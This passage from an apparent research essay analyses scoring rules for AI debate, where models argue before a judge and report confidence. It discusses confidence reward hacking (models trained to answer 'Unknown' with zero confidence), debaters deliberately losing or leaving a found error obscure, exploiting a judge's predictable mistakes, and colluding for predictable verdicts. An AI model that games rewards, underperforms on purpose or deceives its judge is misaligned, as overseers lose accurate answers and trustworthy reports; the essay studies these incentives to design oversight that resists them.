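With k = 2, an honest model with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p). If p is 40%, this is −0.08, so the model would do better to write nonsense with zero confidence and receive 0. The same is true whenever p is below 50%. With k = 1, the expected reward is p², so trying is never worse than giving up.

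If the model can report any probability, no positive weight on the log score is safe, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches zero. A lower limit on reports solves this. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, the lowest possible report was 1/202, and a log score with a weight of about 0.19 caused no hacking.

They tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family. The table shows its accuracy after training with different rewards. Big-Math and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems, and the results here are for problems of medium difficulty. The version of HotpotQA used here has some paragraphs missing.

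| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 74.8% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log, weight 1 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

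With k = 2, the model gave up completely on DeepMath and selectively on HotpotQA, where its number of correct answers fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since giving up raises the expected reward only when the model is likely to be wrong. Selective hacking could be hard to notice during training if accuracy on the other questions is rising.

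An unsafe reward does not always produce hacking. The model trained with k = 2 did about as well as the others on Big-Math, even on hard problems it answered correctly only a third of the time. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse with a log score on HotpotQA, although accuracy fell to 59.5%. In a simpler task, the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution and could give an invalid answer. There, the log score led it to give the invalid answer almost every time. Training can reinforce this strategy only after the model happens to try it, which may explain some of the difference.

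The limit on k matters less in a debate between two fixed answers. A debater that does not know which answer is correct cannot guarantee that it is wrong, and the Brier penalty p(1 − p) is the same for both sides. Any positive reward for correctness therefore makes the likelier side the better choice. The limit applies again if debaters write their own answers or may decline to answer. If the judge's verdict determines the score, a debater can similarly lose on purpose.

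Tan and colleagues also built safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. A reward that leans towards underconfidence might suit debaters, who start out very overconfident, but it could also make them less accurate. The reward at the underconfident end of the range reduced accuracy on medium DeepMath problems to 22.6%.

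### Training debaters that cooperate

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a confidence reward to train debating models in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, although these debaters all try to find the right answer. Five copies of a model answer a question, then read one another's reasoning, answers and confidence. They can revise their answers over five rounds, and the final majority answer becomes the group's answer.

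Zhu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect confidence to help. In a simple model of such debates, identical agents give every answer equal weight, and the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. That belief tends to rise if agents instead give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often correct.

Zhu and colleagues trained the models in two stages. In the first, a model learned to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, rewarded by a log score against the known answer. Training on ordinary questions went badly because the model got most of them right with full confidence, so its responses earned nearly identical rewards and gave the algorithm little to learn from. They switched to 10,000 harder questions, chosen so that accuracy was closer to 50%. Assigning sides at random in a two-sided debate gives a 50% rate automatically.

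In the second stage, the model received other agents' answers and confidence and learned to revise its own. The reward gave a weight of 10 to a correct answer and 3 to the log score. These weights limit confidence reward hacking. If the log score had no further scaling, answering wrongly on purpose would raise the expected reward only when the model's estimated chance of being right was below about 9%.

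Training the models to state confidence reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Discrimination, the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen.

The effect on the group's answers was smaller. On GPQA, graduate-level science questions not used in training, Llama debates with trained confidence were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for a majority vote without debate. For Qwen, the figures were 35.0% and 33.5%. But some of that gain came from training the models to combine answers, which does not require confidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained models the same way without the confidence reward. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added an average of 2.0 percentage points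 for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama across the eight reported scores.

During training, the agents stopped responding to one another and wrote only their final answers. The reward gave them no incentive to discuss anything. The experimenters then added a bonus for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". This may have encouraged discussion, but agents could also earn the bonus by adding the phrases to an otherwise unchanged answer.

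Accurate confidence is easier to train in these debates than in debates before a judge. The agents cooperate and have no judge to persuade. An agent that realises it is wrong can change its answer and be rewarded for being right, whereas a debater with an assigned side has to keep defending it. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to state and use confidence during a discussion, but not whether they would do so while trying to win.

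### From labelled to unlabelled questions

To use this method for debate, an experimenter would have to train debaters on labelled questions and then rely on them for questions nobody can label. This works only if the debaters stay calibrated on those questions, which are probably harder and different in kind.

Damani and colleagues found that models trained with the Brier term were much better calibrated than models trained only for correctness, even on unfamiliar datasets. But they describe calibration on unfamiliar questions as often poor in absolute terms. The Brier-trained models' calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics.

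Question difficulty may cause some of the problem. A model that is nearly always confident can look well calibrated on questions it usually gets right, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that this calibration fails on harder tasks.

People also become more overconfident as questions get harder and tend to be underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time in training and can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones. Its stated confidence will stay fairly close to 60% even on questions where it is right only 20% of the time. If debaters behave like this, they will be most overconfident on the hardest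 questions, where a judge most needs help.

Several papers report that the confidence models state after training varies too little to be very informative. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model trained with correctness plus the Brier score mostly reported high confidence and almost never very low confidence, and its good calibration did not extend to unfamiliar questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that confidence reports on coding problems clustered at a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers. By contrast, the HotpotQA model of Damani and colleagues used most of the confidence range, possibly in part because they removed paragraphs from many training questions, which gave the model a visible reason to be unsure.

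Better training might narrow the gap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model already reports, so a model that never reports 20% cannot learn when to do so. It proposes first training the model on examples that cover a wide range of confidence levels. Lee and Lee had Qwen2.5-7B rate its reasoning separately from its answer, and reduced its calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.20 to 0.16. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to report confidence before and after reasoning, much as a debater might report it before and after hearing its opponent. This method improves calibration on two unfamiliar datasets, but the paper still describes the problem as challenging.

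Other methods don't need labels. One asks a model the same question many times and uses the agreement among its answers as a substitute for correctness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports good results with this method in tests where the unlabelled training questions resembled the test questions. But agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) adjusted four small models as they worked through unlabelled questions and reduced calibration error by 56–78%.

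*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the base model as its reference, meaning the model before the later training that often makes models overconfident. This worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other models tested. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) says the main risk of its findings is too much trust in label-free recalibration. The findings cover one family of models and multiple-choice questions.

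Even a few labels may help. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples were enough to improve calibration substantially by adjusting a model's confidence after the fact. These adjustments did not always carry over to other datasets, so the labelled examples should resemble the questions of interest. A supervisor could pay experts a lot to settle 50 hard questions, then use the answers to correct the debaters' confidence on similar ones. Experts could not settle even 50 moral questions like those Carro and colleagues used.

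Checking whether a model's confidence in competing answers adds up to more than 100% needs no labels. Damani and colleagues found that the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar datasets. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has a model list several answers at once with a probability for each. It scores every probability with the Brier rule and requires the total to stay within 100% when there is a single correct answer. This requirement can prevent contradictory reports, but a debater that gives 90% to the wrong answer and 10% to the right one still meets it.

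Experimenters could also obtain more labels by accepting less reliable ones. The score would then reward a model for predicting whether the checker will mark its answer correct, even when the checker is wrong. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable.

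## Scoring confidence against the judge's verdict

Every debate ends with a verdict, so a supervisor can score a debater's confidence even on questions with no known answer. But the score then rewards the debater for accurately predicting the verdict, and that prediction can differ from what the debater believes about the answer. The size of the difference depends on how often the judge errs and whether the debater can predict those errors.

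### Forecasting a fallible judge

Let q now stand for the debater's belief that its side is true, and r for the probability it reports. The judge accepts a false side with probability e0 and rejects a true side with probability e1. The judge can side with the debater in two ways, by recognising a true side or by falling for a false one. Adding the two gives the probability of a favourable verdict, which is also the best report under any strictly proper scoring rule:

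r = q(1 − e1) + (1 − q)e0

Suppose the judge accepts 30% of false sides and rejects 10% of true ones. A debater that is 90% confident in its side should report 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and one that is 10% confident should report 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The last column of the table shows how much Brier reward a debater loses on average by reporting its actual confidence instead.

| Belief q | Best report r | Cost of reporting q |
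|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.068 |
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.090 |

With this judge, honesty lowers a debater's score the most when the debater thinks its side is false, which is when a supervisor would most want to know. But as long as e0 + e1 is below 1, a debater that is more confident in its side still reports a higher number, so a supervisor who only wants to rank claims can use the reports as they are.

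If exactly one side is true, a judge who accepts the false side also rejects the true one, so the two error rates are equal when averaged over both debaters. They can differ only for a particular role, such as the debater who defends a proof against a critic. The judges in the human debates of Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time, so both rates were 0.16. A debater who had read the story and was certain of the answer would have scored best by reporting 0.84 on the correct side and 0.16 on the wrong one.

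### Correcting the report or the score

Rearranging the formula recovers the belief from the report:

q = (r − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

With the same judge, a report of 0.84 becomes 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, and a report of 0.36 becomes 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. The supervisor can make this correction after the debate without changing how the debater is scored. The division enlarges any mistake in the report, so if a debater misjudges the verdict by 6 points, the corrected figure is off by 10 points. A report of 0.2 would become −0.17, which can't be a probability. That would mean that the error rates are wrong, the debater forecasts badly, or it knows something about how the judge will treat this question.

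Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the correction into the score, so that the debater does best by reporting q in the first place. They adapted the idea from machine learning methods for training on mislabelled data. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores that an ordinary proper rule would give for a report of q if the side were true or false. The surrogate score is:

- if the judge accepts the side: [(1 − e0) S(q, 1) − e1 S(q, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
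- if the judge rejects it: [(1 − e1) S(q, 0) − e0 S(q, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

For a report of 0.9 under the Brier score, S is −0.01 if the side is true and −0.81 if it is false. If the judge accepts 30% of false sides and rejects 10% of true ones, the debater receives about +0.12 when the judge accepts its side and −1.21 when the judge rejects it. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.123 − 0.1 × 1.21 = −0.01 if the side is true, and 0.3 × 0.123 − 0.7 × 1.21 = −0.81 if it is false. These averages match the scores the debater would receive if graded against an answer key.

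The correction makes the score noisier, multiplying its variance for a given report by 1/(1 − e0 − e1)². The factor is 2.8 here, but it would be 100 for a judge who is right only 55% of the time on both true and false sides. When the error rates add up to 1, the verdict carries no information about the truth and the formula divides by zero.

### Finding the error rates

Both corrections need values for e0 and e1. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applied surrogate scores to forecasts about whether scientific studies would replicate, describes the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in for the truth whose error rates are known. In debate, the obvious method is to run debates on labelled questions and count the judge's mistakes. This takes fewer labels than scoring every debate against a known answer, but it assumes that the judge errs equally often on unlabelled questions.

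The judge's error rates also depend on who is arguing. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who heard from a single human expert instead of two debaters accepted 40% of the wrong answers and, based on their overall accuracy, rejected about 12% of the correct ones. When GPT-4 played the expert, judges accepted only 13% of the wrong answers but rejected 26% of the correct ones, perhaps because they could tell when it was arguing for a wrong answer but remained suspicious even when it was arguing for a correct one.

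Suppose a supervisor measured the error rates with GPT-4 and then applied them to the humans. A human expert who knew the answer was wrong would do best to report 0.40, which the correction would turn into (0.40 − 0.13)/0.61, or 44%. Training a debater could easily change the error rates in a similar way, since the debater may get better at defending false answers after the supervisor has measured the rates. The supervisor would therefore have to keep measuring them during training.

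*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to estimate the error rates without any labels, using how often several reports agree. In debate, this would require three judges per question whose errors are independent. Suppose 60% of the proposed answers are correct and the judges have the error rates used above. Then any one judge accepts an answer 66% of the time, any two both accept it 52.2% of the time, and all three accept it 44.8% of the time. Only one pair of error rates fits all three figures.

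Liu and Chen require that the share of correct answers is not exactly half, and that the supervisor knows whether it is above or below half. Otherwise the supervisor could not tell an honest panel from one that always reported the opposite of what it saw. If the supervisor counts by debater, assigning debaters to sides at random makes the share exactly half. The supervisor can avoid this by counting by answer, or by adding questions with known answers to shift the share.

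Independence is harder to arrange, because copies of one judge model that read the same debate will tend to be misled by the same argument. If they always agreed, the version of the method that also estimates the share of correct answers would estimate their error rate as zero.

Liu and colleagues tested their surrogate scores on 14 sets of human forecasts, using other forecasters' reports in place of a judge. In nine of the sets, forecasters' average surrogate scores correlated with their true scores at above 0.8. The surrogate penalties were about 20% too small, and 40% of the forecasters in the top 10% by surrogate score were also in the top 10% by Brier score. The correlations were weaker when each question had only four or five forecasts. The test shows that surrogate scores can measure accuracy fairly well, but because people had made these forecasts for other projects, it doesn't show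 how people or models would behave if they were trying to maximise the scores.

### Errors the debater can foresee

The corrections work only if the debater cannot tell when the judge is especially likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that the noisy outcome is independent of the forecaster's information, given the truth. A debater that knows its side is false must therefore have no further information about whether the judge will accept it.

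Suppose the judge accepts 30% of false sides overall. One fifth of false sides appeal to a common misconception, and the judge accepts those 80% of the time and the rest 17.5% of the time. If a debater is scored directly on the verdict, it should report 80% confidence when defending a misconception, even if it is certain the misconception is false. The surrogate score makes this slightly worse by raising the best report to 83%. Under that score, a debater that expects acceptance with probability v does best by reporting (v − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1), which here is 0.5/0.6.

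If the debater expects the judge to accept the claim more than 90% of the time, the same formula gives a number above 100%, and the debater's best report is 100% confidence in a claim it knows to be false. If the log score replaced the Brier score, the expected reward in this case would grow without limit as the report approached 100%. A designer would have to cap the reports or use a bounded score.

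Debaters can probably foresee many of the judge's errors. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that judges decided wrongly. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Judges also varied in skill. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, so a debater that knew who was judging could have forecast the verdict better than one relying on average error rates.

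A supervisor can measure separate error rates for each judge and each kind of question, which helps as long as the supervisor's categories are as fine as the debater's. But a debater trained on thousands of verdicts may learn regularities in the judge's mistakes that nobody has identified, and its reward increases with each one it uses. Liu and colleagues point out that no mechanism without access to the truth can elicit participants' true forecasts if they have side information with which to coordinate their reports. Knowledge of the judge's habits gives a debater much the same kind of information.

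### Comparison with a reward for winning

The judge's mistakes distort both a reward for accurate confidence and a reward for winning, because both depend on the verdict. Which reward they distort more depends on the kind of mistake and on how the supervisor uses the debater's output.

Rewarding wins works better when the judge's errors are unpredictable. A debater that is allowed to choose its side wins more often by arguing for the answer it believes (with probability 0.84 rather than 0.36 in the earlier example), and this incentive works even if nobody knows the judge's error rates. A confidence report scored against the verdict can be read as a probability of truth only if those rates are known.

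Foreseeable errors reverse the comparison where the choice of side is concerned. Suppose the judge will accept a certain false answer 80% of the time and the true answer only 20% of the time. Under a win reward, a debater that knows this expects 0.8 for defending the false answer and 0.2 for defending the true one, so it has a strong reason to pick the false one. If it is scored only on its forecast, it expects a Brier reward of −0.16 either way and has no reason to prefer the falsehood. (It may gain by making the verdict more predictable, which is a separate problem.)

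A debater scored against the judge's verdict is predicting the judge, so its stated confidence does harm when someone treats it as a second opinion on the answer. A supervisor who sees the judge accept an answer that the debater gave 80% may think that two sources agree, but the prediction will match the verdict most reliably on the judge's most predictable mistakes. A reward for winning gives nobody reason to trust the stated confidence in the first place. Verdict scoring is therefore worse than rewarding wins if the stated confidence is meant to catch the judge's errors, but less harmful if the main worry is that debaters will choose to argue for popular falsehoods.

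### Verdicts given as probabilities

When the judge states a probability instead of choosing a side, the debater has more to forecast. It is better to give the debater the average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by the judge's probability, than to draw one outcome at random with that probability and score the debater on it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) note in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that, for the log score, averaging leaves the incentive unchanged and removes some of the noise.

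If the judge's final probability is v and the debater reported r, the average Brier reward is −(r − v)² − v(1 − v). The second term does not depend on the report, so the best report is still the judge's average final probability. The term matters only if the debater can influence v, in which case it rewards the debater for making the judge more certain.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes proxy scoring rules, which apply a proper scoring rule directly to a probability, such as the judge's, in place of the true outcome. According to Liu and colleagues, these rules still give an incentive for honesty when the probability is an unbiased proxy for the truth. In a debate, this means the judge's expected probability would have to equal the debater's own belief, and even a calibrated judge can fall well short of that.

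Suppose a judge always ends at either 70% or 30%, on questions where each side is equally likely to be true. The sides that receive 70% are true 70% of the time, so the judge is calibrated. A debater that knows its side is true expects the judge to end at 70% with probability 0.7 and at 30% with probability 0.3, so its best report is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it knew its side was false, its best report would be 0.42. Both reports are pulled toward 50% because the judge, though honest and calibrated, knows less than the debater.

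The earlier correction still works here if the judge's average probabilities replace the error rates. The judge gives a false side 0.42 on average and a true side 0.58, which is 0.42 short of certainty, so a report of 0.58 becomes (0.58 − 0.42)/0.16 = 1. But real judges are not perfectly calibrated. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges were somewhat underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it, and when they reported at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time. A debater would also learn to predict these calibration errors.

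### An honest opinion as a training signal

So far the judge has simply said which side is probably right. This is arguably a poor way to train debaters, because a judge who gives an honest opinion often fails to reward better arguing.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One debater could state the sum of each half of the list and ask its opponent which is wrong. They could then split the disputed half the same way, and repeat until they reach two numbers that the judge can add. This exposes a false total only if debaters reliably challenge false claims. Early in training they do not, so an honest judge has little reason to believe an unchallenged claim about half the list, and a debater gains little by making one. A debater may also gain little by catching its opponent in a false statement, because one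 side's mistake is weak evidence about the sum if both sides argue badly.

Late in training, the opposite problem can appear. If one debater picks its answer first and the other must pick a different one, a judge will learn that the first debater is usually right. The judge may then dismiss the second debater's objections as probable lies, so the first debater can be careless or dishonest with little risk.

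It would help if the judge treated a statement as defensible when the opponent had time to challenge it and did not, and relied on personal judgement only when no time was left. If the opponent challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement and the judge decides the debate on it alone. This gives debaters a reason to justify their own claims and to learn which of their opponent's claims to attack. The assumption that unchallenged statements are defensible is false at the start of training, and how much a judge can infer from it even at the end is an open question. Assigning debaters to yes and no, instead of letting one choose first, removes most of the problem late in training, although many questions have no clean yes-or-no form. Initial training on human debates could supply some of the signal that is missing early in training.

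If the judge stays at 50% whatever the debaters say, a debater scored against the verdict does best by always reporting 50%, and no correction can recover what the debater knows. The error rates e0 and e1 then sum to 1.

If a stricter judge rules against anyone caught in a falsehood, debaters learn to avoid falsehoods, but the verdict becomes a worse guide to which side is true. A debater on the correct side that has made one false statement should then forecast a loss. Michael and colleagues told their judges to decide which answer was right rather than to punish lies as heavily as possible. The judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, and in 8% of the wrongly decided debates the honest debater had been caught saying something false.

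The judge could give a ruling on the arguments, which would determine any reward for winning, and separately an honest probability that the debater's side is right, which would be used to score the debater's stated confidence. This probability would still reflect the judge's errors, but it would not include penalties for arguing badly.

### Replacing the verdict with other reports

If the judge causes the distortion, a designer might try to do without one. Peer prediction methods score a participant's report by comparing it with other participants' reports on the same question. In the simplest version, each participant earns more the closer its report is to another's. Market making, a proposal specific to AI debate, instead keeps a human judge and trains a model to predict the judge's final opinion.

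Rewarding agreement does not by itself reward honesty. Suppose two debaters start at 50% confidence in an answer, and each examines the evidence. The first reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time and the second 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the first concludes that the answer is true, its confidence is 0.8. But the second will report 0.7 with probability 0.62 and 0.3 otherwise, an average of about 0.55. If the first is rewarded for matching the second, it should therefore report 0.55 instead of 0.8. Letting the second debater see the first report before answering removes this reason to hedge but creates a reason to exaggerate. A more extreme report pulls the second debater towards certainty, and two extreme reports that roughly agree score better than two moderate ones that agree exactly.

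Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by scoring participants against someone who knows much more. Participants report in turn, each seeing all earlier reports, and after each report the process stops with a fixed probability. The last few participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns a log-type score for how much their report improved on the previous one, measured against the final report. The final participant has seen many independent pieces of evidence, so no single earlier report can move the final report much, and the final report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

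Their proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting while everyone else is honest, rests on five assumptions:

- Participants are rational, update their beliefs correctly and want only to maximise their expected payment, and all of them know this.
- They share the same prior beliefs, and know that they do.
- Different private evidence always leads a participant to a different belief.
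- Given the truth, each participant's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Nobody's evidence is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

The number of participants needed is a practical obstacle. If each participant's evidence is right 70% of the time, the paper's general bound guarantees that a participant's forecast of the final report is within 5 points of its own belief once the final participant has 26 further pieces of independent evidence. Fewer may suffice in practice, but a debate has only two debaters, often copies of one model. Copies share training and therefore misconceptions, so their evidence isn't independent however many of them take part. They would reward one another for repeating their shared mistakes, much as a fallible judge would reward debaters for predicting the judge's mistakes.

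These methods also have equilibria in which nobody reports anything useful, such as everyone always saying yes. The design of Srinivasan and colleagues gives no reward in that case, because no report improves on the one before. The problem is real in simpler schemes, and Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people settled on untruthful equilibria more often than on the truthful one.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls "self-resolving market" a misnomer for the Srinivasan design, since participants report in sequence to a mechanism instead of trading with each other. It is sceptical of an ordinary prediction market that pays out on its own closing price, which would be a bubble with no underlying value. One market on scientific replications paid out this way after the replications ran late, and it predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders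 had believed throughout that the real outcomes would decide their payments.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes scoring a language model by how much its answer helps an expert model predict other models' answers. The paper presents this as a way to resist deception by stronger models when evaluating and training models under weak supervision. The reward still depends on the other models' answers containing information about the truth. If they all share a mistake, an answer that repeats it may help the expert most.

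## How scoring changes what a debater gains by arguing

A debater scored on its forecast of the verdict also influences that verdict by arguing. The scoring rule therefore affects how hard the debater argues as well as the confidence it reports, and a debater can sometimes raise its score by arguing badly.

### The gain from a better argument

Let p be the probability that a debater's side gets the verdict, and suppose the debater reports p accurately. The gain from arguing slightly better is the slope of its expected reward as p rises. (The figures below are a fresh calculation from the definition of the Brier score, not a published result about debate.)

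| Reward | Expected reward | Gain from raising p | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score of the report | −p(1 − p) | 2p − 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the two | p² | 2p | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 |

Suppose a debater with a 20% chance of winning thinks of an argument that would raise its chance by one percentage point. Making the argument raises its expected reward by 0.01 if it is rewarded only for winning, but lowers it by 0.006 if it is rewarded only by the Brier score. If its reward is the sum of the two, the expected reward rises by 0.004.

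Once a debater has committed to a reported confidence below 50% that it will win, it gets a higher reward by losing. If it has reported 20%, its Brier reward is −0.64 when it wins and −0.04 when it loses, so winning lowers its reward by 0.6. In general, a debater that has reported r gains 2r − 1 by winning instead of losing.

Scoring the report against a known answer avoids this problem, but any reason to argue well then has to come from a win reward.

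### Throwing a debate

A debater that has a 20% chance of winning and reports 20% expects a Brier reward of −0.16. It can raise its expected reward by throwing the debate. If it argues badly enough to cut its chance to 5% and reports 5%, it expects about −0.05. If it makes sure it loses and reports 0%, it gets 0, the best possible score.

The likely winner can also gain by losing on purpose. If it has an 80% chance of winning, slightly better arguments raise its expected reward, but abandoning its case would raise that reward from −0.16 to 0, and losing on purpose is usually easier than guaranteeing a win. Two debaters can even get perfect scores in every debate if, for example, the first speaker always concedes, but the judge would then learn nothing about the question.

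Throwing a debate does the most damage when the judge is likely to be wrong. The debater in the earlier example had found an error in a proof but had only a 40% chance of winning. Its gain from explaining the error more clearly is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so it does better by leaving the error obscure.

Models can learn this sort of strategy. When Tan and colleagues trained models with rewards that could be gamed through stated confidence, some gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Those models had no opponent, though, whereas a debater that gains by losing may face an opponent that also gains by losing.

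Throwing might also appear only late in training. Untrained debaters are overconfident, and the gain from winning depends on the confidence they reported. A debater that reports 83% scores 0.66 more if it wins than if it loses, even if its real chance of winning is 30%. Once training has taught it to report 30%, it scores 0.4 less if it wins. A short training run could therefore improve calibration with no sign of throwing, even though better calibration creates the incentive to throw.

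If the judge gives a probability instead of choosing a side, the designer might penalise the squared difference between the debater's forecast and the judge's final probability. This removes the reward for pushing the judge towards certainty but creates a reward for leaving the judge's view unchanged. If the judge starts at 50% and neither debater says anything useful, a forecast of 50% gets a perfect score.

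Economists have studied related problems with human forecasters. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company whose employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully, which may encourage sabotage. They describe all the proper scoring rules that avoid rewarding actions that harm the principal, the person who wants the forecast. With n forecasters, avoiding such rewards multiplies the principal's payments by a factor proportional to n in the worst case.

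Large rewards are less of a problem in AI training, where the reward is only a number. Identifying which actions harm the supervisor is harder, because the supervisor wants the correct side to win but does not know which side that is. The designer can therefore at most ensure that each debater gains by arguing better.

### Adding a reward for winning

If the designer adds a win reward with weight λ to the Brier score, a debater's gain from raising p, its chance of winning, becomes λ + 2p − 1. This gain is smallest when p is close to zero, where it is about λ − 1, so a weight of at least 1 ensures that a debater never gains by lowering its chance of winning.

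A smaller weight gives some debaters a reason to lose on purpose. With λ = 0.5, the expected reward is p(p − 0.5), where p is the debater's chance of winning, and this is negative whenever p is between zero and 50%. A debater that cannot reach 50% would do better to lose deliberately and receive 0. The same arithmetic applies to a model that answers questions alone and gives up on the hard ones.

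*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) derives a more general condition for workers who help predict when they will finish a task. A worker can always take longer than necessary, for instance to make a late prediction come true. The score combines a proper scoring rule for the prediction with a payment that depends on when the worker finishes. Working as fast as possible is always best if finishing sooner adds more to the payment than finishing later could add to the prediction score.

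In a debate, the win reward must outweigh the steepest downward slope of G, the expected score of an honest forecaster. For the Brier score, that slope is −1, so the win reward needs a weight of at least 1. For the log score, the slope at p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is −1.4 at 20%, −4.6 at 1%, and falls without limit as p approaches 0. No fixed win reward is large enough unless the designer limits the probabilities debaters can report. If reports must stay between 1% and 99%, a weight of 4.6 is enough.

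Bacon and colleagues also wanted to prevent the worker from colluding with a manager who predicts when the work will finish. Under one simple pair of rules, they would both benefit if the manager predicted a late finish and the worker slowed down to match. Bacon and colleagues prevent this by giving both a reason to want an early finish. Debaters cannot share a goal like this, because one wins only if the other loses.

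When the reward is the sum of a win reward and a Brier score, the debaters jointly gain from a predictable verdict. In an even contest, each expects 0.25. If they took turns conceding, the winner would get 1 and the loser 0, for an average of 0.5. The debater whose turn it was to concede could usually do better by arguing properly instead, so debaters trained separately may not learn to take turns. Rewarding each debater with its own score minus its opponent's would remove the joint gain.

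Even when neither debater has a reason to throw, the sum gives the likely winner more reason to work than the likely loser.

| Weight on winning, λ | Gain at p = 0.2 | Gain at p = 0.8 | Likely winner's gain relative to likely loser's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 1.1 times |

This could change verdicts, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose each debater's effort is proportional to what it gains by raising its own chance of winning. Suppose also that under a win reward, each side's effort adds 5 percentage points to its chance. The two efforts cancel out, so a side that starts with a 70% chance stays at 70%. Under the sum with λ = 1, the stronger side's effort adds 7.5 points and the weaker side's adds 2.5, so the stronger side's chance rises to 75%.

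Pushing the judge further towards the side it already favours helps only when that side is correct. If the correct side starts with a 70% chance of winning, its chance rises to 75%, but if it starts at 30%, its chance falls to 25%. If four-fifths of the questions are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the judge's overall accuracy rises from 62% to 65%. A supervisor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the fall on the questions where the judge most needed help.

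A larger weight on winning reduces the imbalance, but it also makes accuracy a smaller part of the reward. With λ = 10, a report that is wrong by 20 percentage points lowers the reward by 0.04 on average, while losing instead of winning lowers it by around 10. An honest report is still best if the judge cannot see it, but such a small penalty may be hard to detect in training among much larger random changes in reward.

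The imbalance between the two sides also depends on the training algorithm. Some versions of GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question, divide the differences in reward by the spread of rewards within the group. If all the responses report 20% confidence, this division makes the small reward gap between winning and losing affect training as much as a large one, so the imbalance would largely disappear. The division doesn't change which outcome earns more, so debaters would still learn to throw debates if λ were too small. Tan and colleagues left this step out.

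A cleaner solution is to train the argument only on the win reward and the stated confidence only on the accuracy score. The gain from a better argument would then be exactly 1 for both sides, and neither could improve its accuracy score by arguing badly. However, one network produces both the argument and the stated confidence, so training one could still affect the other.

### When the judge can see the report

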